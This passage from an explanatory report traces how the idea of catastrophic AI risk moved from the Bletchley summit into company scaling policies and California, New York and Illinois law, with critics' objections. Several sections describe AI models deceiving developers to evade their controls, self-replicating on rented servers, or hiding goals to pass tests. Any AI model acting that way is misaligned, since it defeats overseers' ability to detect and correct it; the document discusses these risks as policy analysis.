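Officials chose two kinds of danger as the summit's topic, misuse and loss of control, which left bias, copyright and jobs largely outside its scope. The term "frontier AI" can be traced to a paper published in July, in which researchers from think tanks, universities, OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft proposed regulating "frontier" models, including by licensing them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, presented the paper to Sunak's advisers. By September the government had adopted the word for both its summit and its taskforce.

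### What the countries signed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The declaration that governments signed there warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It attributes the danger partly to misuse and partly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also covers human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, so a government with no interest in the risk of losing control of AI could find its own concerns in the text.

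The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. (The meaning of China's signature is discussed in the section on China.) Signing required little of them, as it had of the companies in May. They agreed to study the risks together, to develop policies that could differ from country to country, and to meet again, but none accepted a limit on what they could build.

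The Bletchley Declaration departed considerably from the extinction statement published five months earlier. The statement had warned of extinction without naming a cause, whereas the declaration named two causes, misuse and problems of control, and a milder outcome. The declaration is more useful to a ministry, because officials can commission research on those causes but can do little with a warning of extinction alone.

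The AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, grew out of the taskforce and kept Hogarth as chair. Its job was to test advanced models and prevent unpleasant surprises for the country. It had staff and money but no legal power to demand access to a model, so Britain had not reached the fourth stage.

### The charge of capture

Critics thought a small circle had steered the government. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, examined the members of the taskforce, and Byline Times published the results before the summit in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky when the funder made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had co-founded an investment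 firm that took money from Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Bengio's institute had accepted several million dollars from Google.

Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations also had money from such funders. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, called the new focus a dangerous distraction from the harms AI was already causing. Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had told colleagues in his field not to place staff in government, because nobody could trust them to regulate companies to which they had such close ties.

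A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had shaped policy and said the government had consulted widely on the white paper. In its first progress report, the taskforce promised that appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. When The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not reply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before today's AI laboratories existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation despite the industry's objections.

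Haydn Belfield, who had compared AI researchers with nuclear arms controllers, said that think tanks like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. He thought the world had simply become more dangerous. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told TIME she was almost worried that the attention to extreme risks had "gone too far". She wanted more work on inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power, and had urged officials to invite AI ethics specialists to the discussions around the summit.

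A former employer, a shared house and an investment are fair reasons to demand disclosure. Research grants are a weaker reason, since they usually pay for students and equipment. Google's money also hardly explains why Bengio asked Google to stop training its largest models. The critics treated the technology companies and the effective altruists as if they had the same interests, although they disagreed about regulation.

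Belfield's answer explains why ministers were listening in 2023 but not why they heard about extinction first. Any government might have responded to ChatGPT, and different advisers could have presented it as a problem of fraud, copyright or employment. Sunak's meetings, the taskforce's appointments and the borrowed vocabulary all suggest that a network helped to choose the subject. That network had much less influence over the remedy. The government did not adopt the licensing proposal sent to Downing Street. Companies at the summit agreed to let governments test their new models but were free to withdraw.

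## How companies and lawmakers defined catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, several companies and then three American states defined catastrophic risk as a list of smaller dangers, most of them with a threshold, instead of a single danger to everybody. Companies and courts can do little with a one-sentence warning about extinction, because engineers need to know which test result should delay a product and judges need to know how much harm counts.

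### What a model would have to be able to do

In September 2023, four months after Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined catastrophic risk as devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic identified the abilities a model would need to cause such devastation and sorted them into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if it gave a would-be attacker much more help than a search engine or textbook could, or showed early signs of being able to operate on its own.

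Anthropic promised to test its models as it trained them and to have the safeguards for the next level ready, such as better protection against theft, before a model reached that level. If it could not, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards, or keep developing one that still scored critical. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly included existential risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, listed "critical capability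 levels", one of which was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

Engineers could now investigate the fear that people might permanently lose control of a machine by testing whether a model could get money, rent a server and start a copy of itself. *Concrete Problems* had similarly used the example of a cleaning robot in 2016 to turn broad worries about AI into practical research questions. But the companies' frameworks still addressed the risk of mass death, and they said what the company would do if a model failed a test.

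Each company also decided for itself which dangers to list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

### From one company to sixteen

The companies developed this format in contact with one another and with outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, had worked out the general idea of tying safeguards to thresholds and had advised Anthropic on its policy. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, let their staff compare tests and agree on common terms. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

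At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted a dozen published policies by early 2025.

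Governments hosted the signing, but the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that missed one. That made the commitments easy to sign, as the extinction statement had been. Signatories did have to do more than sign, since a framework needs staff to run the tests. On the four-stage scale, most signatories moved from endorsement to institution, although a company could do so without holding any opinion about extinction.

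### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped its earlier promise to pause development unilaterally. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would not slow development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out what Anthropic will do by itself, chiefly publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

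Anthropic gave several reasons, including that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In May 2025, for example, the company applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though no test had shown that it had. Another reason was slow progress by governments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

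Competition explains why a company should stop promising to pause, whereas ambiguous tests are a good reason only to rewrite the thresholds. If a rival will build the same system anyway, Anthropic would lose influence by stopping and might not make anyone safer. Altman made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, and it is just as self-fulfilling here.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it judged reasonable. He still thought it more honest to break a promise openly than to ignore it. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to such complaints that the policy had always allowed for revision, especially if other developers did not make similar commitments. Readers had understood the policy as the company "binding ourselves to the mast". By July, Anthropic had revised the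 new version four more times.

### The executive order and SB 1047

The US government had started to define catastrophic risk in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. The order addressed models that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

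California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, drew on the order's concepts, as Inside Global Tech observed, and used the same figure of 10²⁶. One of the bill's official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. *SB 1047* (2024), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter from employees of AI companies who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

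The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is about "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill never mentions extinction. Its campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the models of the day could not yet cause such harm but that models trained in the next couple of years might.

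The bill's requirements were closer to the existential-risk frame than its wording was. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, including every copy the developer controlled. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required a yearly independent audit. Wiener nevertheless called it a "commonsense measure" that codified what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

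Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024). According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people used them, so it would miss small models used for dangerous work. That can't have been the decisive objection, because the law he signed exactly a year later also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The new law dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its audit.

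### Three states adopt one definition

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to match those recommendations. The Assembly committee's later analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor", and *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a "weaker sequel". An earlier draft had kept the independent audits but postponed them to 2030, according to the committee's analysis of that draft; the final law did not include them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic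 Risk* (2025).

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a version that used California's definitions, dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

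Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

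The wording of the state laws is evidence that ideas spread between them. California's law lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention", an obvious concern in that state, among AI's possible benefits. The New York State Senate (2026) listed the same benefit in the same place, between medicine and climate. All three state laws also took the figure of 10²⁶ operations from the federal order, which is no longer in force.

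*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. New York's legislators copied the sentence without the examples, though their definition of catastrophic risk still includes loss of control.

Each state also assigned the danger to a part of its existing government, which Acharya would call localization. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to an emergency management agency in Illinois, and to the financial regulator in New York.

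### The definitions side by side

The table sets the companies' definitions beside the legal ones. "Weapon" here means a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, except in OpenAI's row.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Causes | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Misuse, or a model acting against its designers' intent | Anthropic |
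| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model with limited oversight; other harms as grave | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or extensively retraining one |
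| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapon; crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Those that had trained such a model and spent over $100 million on computing |
| SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident | Expert-level help with a weapon; cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |

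The three enacted laws exclude harm from information that was already public and from lawful activity of the federal government. The New York and Illinois laws also specify that a fall in share prices is not damage; without that exclusion, a billion-dollar stock market loss caused by an alarming announcement might have counted as a catastrophe.

The laws differ mainly in what happens after a definition applies. The Illinois column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

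| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks only from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

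### A blackout that kills 60 people

In a hypothetical case, a customer sets a leading model to trade electricity contracts and leaves it unsupervised. The model breaks into a regional grid's control system to move prices, and the power fails for three days in winter. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and property damage comes to $700 million. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Its developer earns billions of dollars a year, sells the model in all three states, and could have foreseen such an accident.

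| Definition | Covers the blackout? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Far below thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | The same |
| SB 1047 | Yes | A cyberattack on critical infrastructure with damage above $500 million, whether or not 60 deaths are "mass casualties" |
| RAISE Act as passed | No | Fewer than 100 casualties and less than $1 billion |
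| SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | More than 50 deaths in one incident, from an unsupervised cyberattack |

If the model in the story had instead caused three separate blackouts a month apart, each killing 20 people, the enacted laws would not cover any of them, because those laws count deaths in a single incident. SB 1047 would have applied because it covered a "series of cyberattacks". If a criminal had directed the model throughout, the enacted laws would probably not apply, because they cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have applied if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

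The enacted laws have no equivalent of Bostrom's separate class for terminal harms to humanity. An event that killed everyone would meet every definition in the table, but the laws put it in the same category as one that killed 51 people and impose the same duties for both.

### What the laws made enforceable

The narrower definition was easier to enforce. A court can decide whether a company published a document or reported an incident within 72 hours. It would be almost impossible for a prosecutor to prove that a company had raised the probability of human extinction, and hard for the company to show that it had not.

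The laws also adopted the companies' own frameworks. GovAI describes the company policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's rules, which use the term "systemic risk". California's legislators found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and then made them compulsory. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety promises risked little more than embarrassment. A large developer must now write a framework, publish it and follow it, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

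Parts of the statutes come close to the older fears. Eleven years after *Superintelligence*, California's Business and Professions Code included a version of Bostrom's worry about machines that behave well only while they are weak. Developers must report any model that uses deception to get round their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and send summaries to the state, normally every three months.

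Still, these duties are light for the companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In California, compliance depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Illinois went further by requiring an outside auditor, a duty with "no analog" in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

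The laws also don't prevent a company from doing what Anthropic did in February 2026. A developer chooses its own thresholds and may loosen them if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No state requires anyone to pause training, and the companies that paused in 2026 chose to do so.

### Harms without an incident

The definitions all require a datable event with casualties, but people could lose control of their future without one. Pueyo's firms that grow without benefiting anyone are one example. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent, and may stop doing so once machines can supply the work. This could happen even if every model followed its instructions. If people lost control permanently, that would be an existential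 catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but California, New York and Illinois would not require any developer to report it.

A legislator could fairly argue that catastrophic-risk laws are the wrong tool for slow losses of income and influence. Governments deal with those through taxation, competition law and labour law, and it is hard to see how a developer would report the declining importance of voters as an incident. But officials who treat catastrophic-risk laws as the legal form of the existential-risk frame leave out half of it, the risk from these gradual losses.

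The other gap concerns sudden, unforeseen disasters. Company frameworks and state laws both depend on somebody noticing that a model is dangerous, usually in a test, and a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value the keys for themselves, and in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A more capable system that wanted to disempower people might deliberately hide that goal, and the duty to report a deceptive model does not help if nobody detects the deception.

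Thorstad himself doubts that this danger is as large as its advocates believe. They have to show that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks examples from very simple systems, such as the key collector, fall far short of that. He asked GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. If he is right, it matters little that the laws don't cover goals that no test can find. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how a stronger system would act with access to money and computers, and a system with hidden goals could give the same answer.

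From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

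## Objections, rival frames and American party politics, 2020 to 2026

Opponents of the existential-risk frame rejected it for three reasons. Scholars of AI's social effects said talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Critics of the technology industry said the frame served the largest companies. A group of investors called it a panic that would slow economic growth in the United States and end its lead over China. By 2025 the investors' view was close to official policy in Washington, although many Republicans never accepted it.

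### Harms that already exist

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on AI ethics until December 2020, when she lost her post in a dispute over a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper criticised large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for using a lot of energy, repeating prejudices from the internet and producing text so fluent that readers assume there is intent behind it. The pause letter of March 2023 cited this paper. Within days, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected that the letter focused on imaginary minds and ignored exploited workers, floods of fake text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The Future of Life Institute had extended its frame to include their concerns, but they rejected this.

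These critics blame the companies that build and sell AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps, including one from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. According to the paper, the institute wants technology to answer to marginalised communities, who should be able to refuse a harmful system even if engineers can build it. A *Nature* editorial took a similar line in June 2023, calling fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the passage.

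Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made the objection in academic form by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, frequent appeals to machine consciousness, and hardly any discussion of infrastructure or corporate power. They excluded books and forum posts, where much of the best-known writing appeared, so their review is a better criticism of the journals than of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he was one of the frame's most prominent opponents.

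### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the distraction argument out as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
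4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and his colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so their reasoning deserves extra scrutiny.

They see no evidence that the warnings attracted investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, and they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation. They are probably right about 2023, but the frame had brought money into the industry years earlier, when it helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started.

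Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives by arguing that business leaders dominate policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy executives did so by playing risks down. This explains why Altman and Amodei had access to a prime minister, but not why existential threats appeared in the statement issued after their meeting. There is little evidence either way on how companies steer discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention one example of a company responding to a present harm: Google's chief executive took an image generator offline in February 2024 and called its biased pictures "unacceptable".

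The evidence for the critics' claim about politicians is mixed. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. Governor Newsom signed several bills on faked images and other current problems around the time he vetoed SB 1047. The Bletchley summit fits the claim better, since three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. British officials said other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

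### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

The second premise rests on the assumption that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

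Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

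The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with the group that read nothing. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
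| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously and did not reliably reduce concern about anything else. The only result suggesting distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

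Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". She had tested it on members of the public who read five headlines once, and months of news coverage might have a different effect.

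Her experiments also don't measure how legislators divide their time. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee can't use the same morning for two hearings. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year, four of them on discrimination or fraud by AI, and then gives three of the ten to extinction. If those three replace hearings on farm policy, AI's present harms still get the same amount of time. But if they replace hearings on discrimination, the critics are right, even if every member still cares about discrimination as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

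The limited evidence on institutions after spring 2023 mostly goes against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. That November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a technology trade group, and only a few of the new laws dealt with catastrophe. But ChatGPT raised interest in all AI topics, so work on present harms could still have grown less than it would have without the extinction statement.

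### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have improved on the tobacco industry's method. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, exaggerate a future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful machines can control them. He suspects that the strategy's real target in 2023 was the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation.

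Other critics think the companies want rules that keep rivals out. In evidence to the British Parliament, Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and seldom agrees with Andreessen, made much the same argument. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, note that a House of Lords committee cited the two side by side in its report. The committee also concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it would not rule out a catastrophe.

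Kayser-Bril infers the companies' motives from their behaviour and offers no internal documents. His main example is the pause letter, whose industry signatories, including Musk, went on building AI. Musk did set up a new AI company that same month, but a non-profit wrote the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Shane Legg had spoken of the danger in 2011 and Sam Altman in 2015, before their companies had anything to sell, though they could still have found the belief convenient later.

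Lobbying is a better test of whether the largest companies wanted regulation to shut out competitors, because companies with that aim should have supported the bills that legislators wrote. In May 2023 Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both suggested a new federal agency, and Altman wanted it to license powerful models. But when California legislators wrote a bill in 2024, SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his own company.

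In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that followed. Self-interest could explain this, because the law mostly required Anthropic to do what it was already doing and made its large rivals do the same. But the law seems unlikely to keep small rivals out of the market, since its heavier duties apply only to large developers.

The claim that companies invoked extinction to obtain protective regulation therefore fits Altman's testimony in 2023 but not his company's conduct a year later. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that several companies would say AI might end humanity as long as they could choose their own precautions, but resisted when a legislature tried to impose them.

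### Growth and the lead over China

Marc Andreessen made the accelerationist case in two essays in 2023. He argued that AI would raise productivity, cure diseases and make almost everything cheaper, so slowing it down would cause preventable deaths. He thought the greatest danger was that China would come to dominate the technology. He also repeated the company-interest objection, describing an alliance between sincere believers in doom and executives who stood to profit from regulation. The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for the same campaign against progress, although Gebru, who works in tech ethics, opposed the existential-risk frame.

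Andreessen dismissed the danger because AI is computer code, with no wish to kill anyone. Arthur Samuel had made the same objection to Norbert Wiener in 1960, although Wiener's worry never depended on a machine having a will. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would lead to deaths is stronger, because people do die when a cure is delayed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* had weighed speed against safety and favoured safety. Whether to slow AI therefore depends on how likely the disaster is and whether delay would prevent it.

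China is a serious problem for proposals that one country pause alone, because if a rival government would build an uncontrollable system anyway, stopping at home would not save anybody. This argument is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which requires companies to publish a safety plan and report accidents. A lead in AI is also worth having only if the leader can control what it builds.

Estimates of the cost to growth are weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The figure also covers all state AI laws, most of which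 have nothing to do with catastrophe.

The two sides seem to want similar things, despite the talk of panics and cartels. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress with time to correct mistakes, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, new evidence about AI could change the argument in a way that accusations of bad faith cannot.

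### When state legislators agreed

American politicians did not at first divide over AI by party. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to fix, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said they were a major concern.

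Democrats and Republicans differed more over what to do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI, and they thought it more important to listen to private companies. Only about 2% of those invited took part in the survey. It was conducted nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, so it can describe views at the starting point but not the change that followed.

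Jacobson and her colleagues also studied the votes and testimony on four sets of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can trigger a partisan fight.

| Trigger | Where the parties came together | Where they divided |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Secret software for deciding who gets bail (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance prices (Colorado, 2021) |
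| Which policy tool they propose | Telling job applicants about AI and asking their consent (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
| Who takes part | Six academics in favour, with police and other users split (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights groups, with no academics (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which area of policy it falls under | Facial recognition in schools as well as policing (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) |

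In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the bail software was free of bias. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if software let more people out without bail, helped him. Opponents denied there was any bias, so he dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the software. The amended bill passed unanimously. Jacobson and her colleagues call such manoeuvres "subsystem shopping", the search for an area of policy where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

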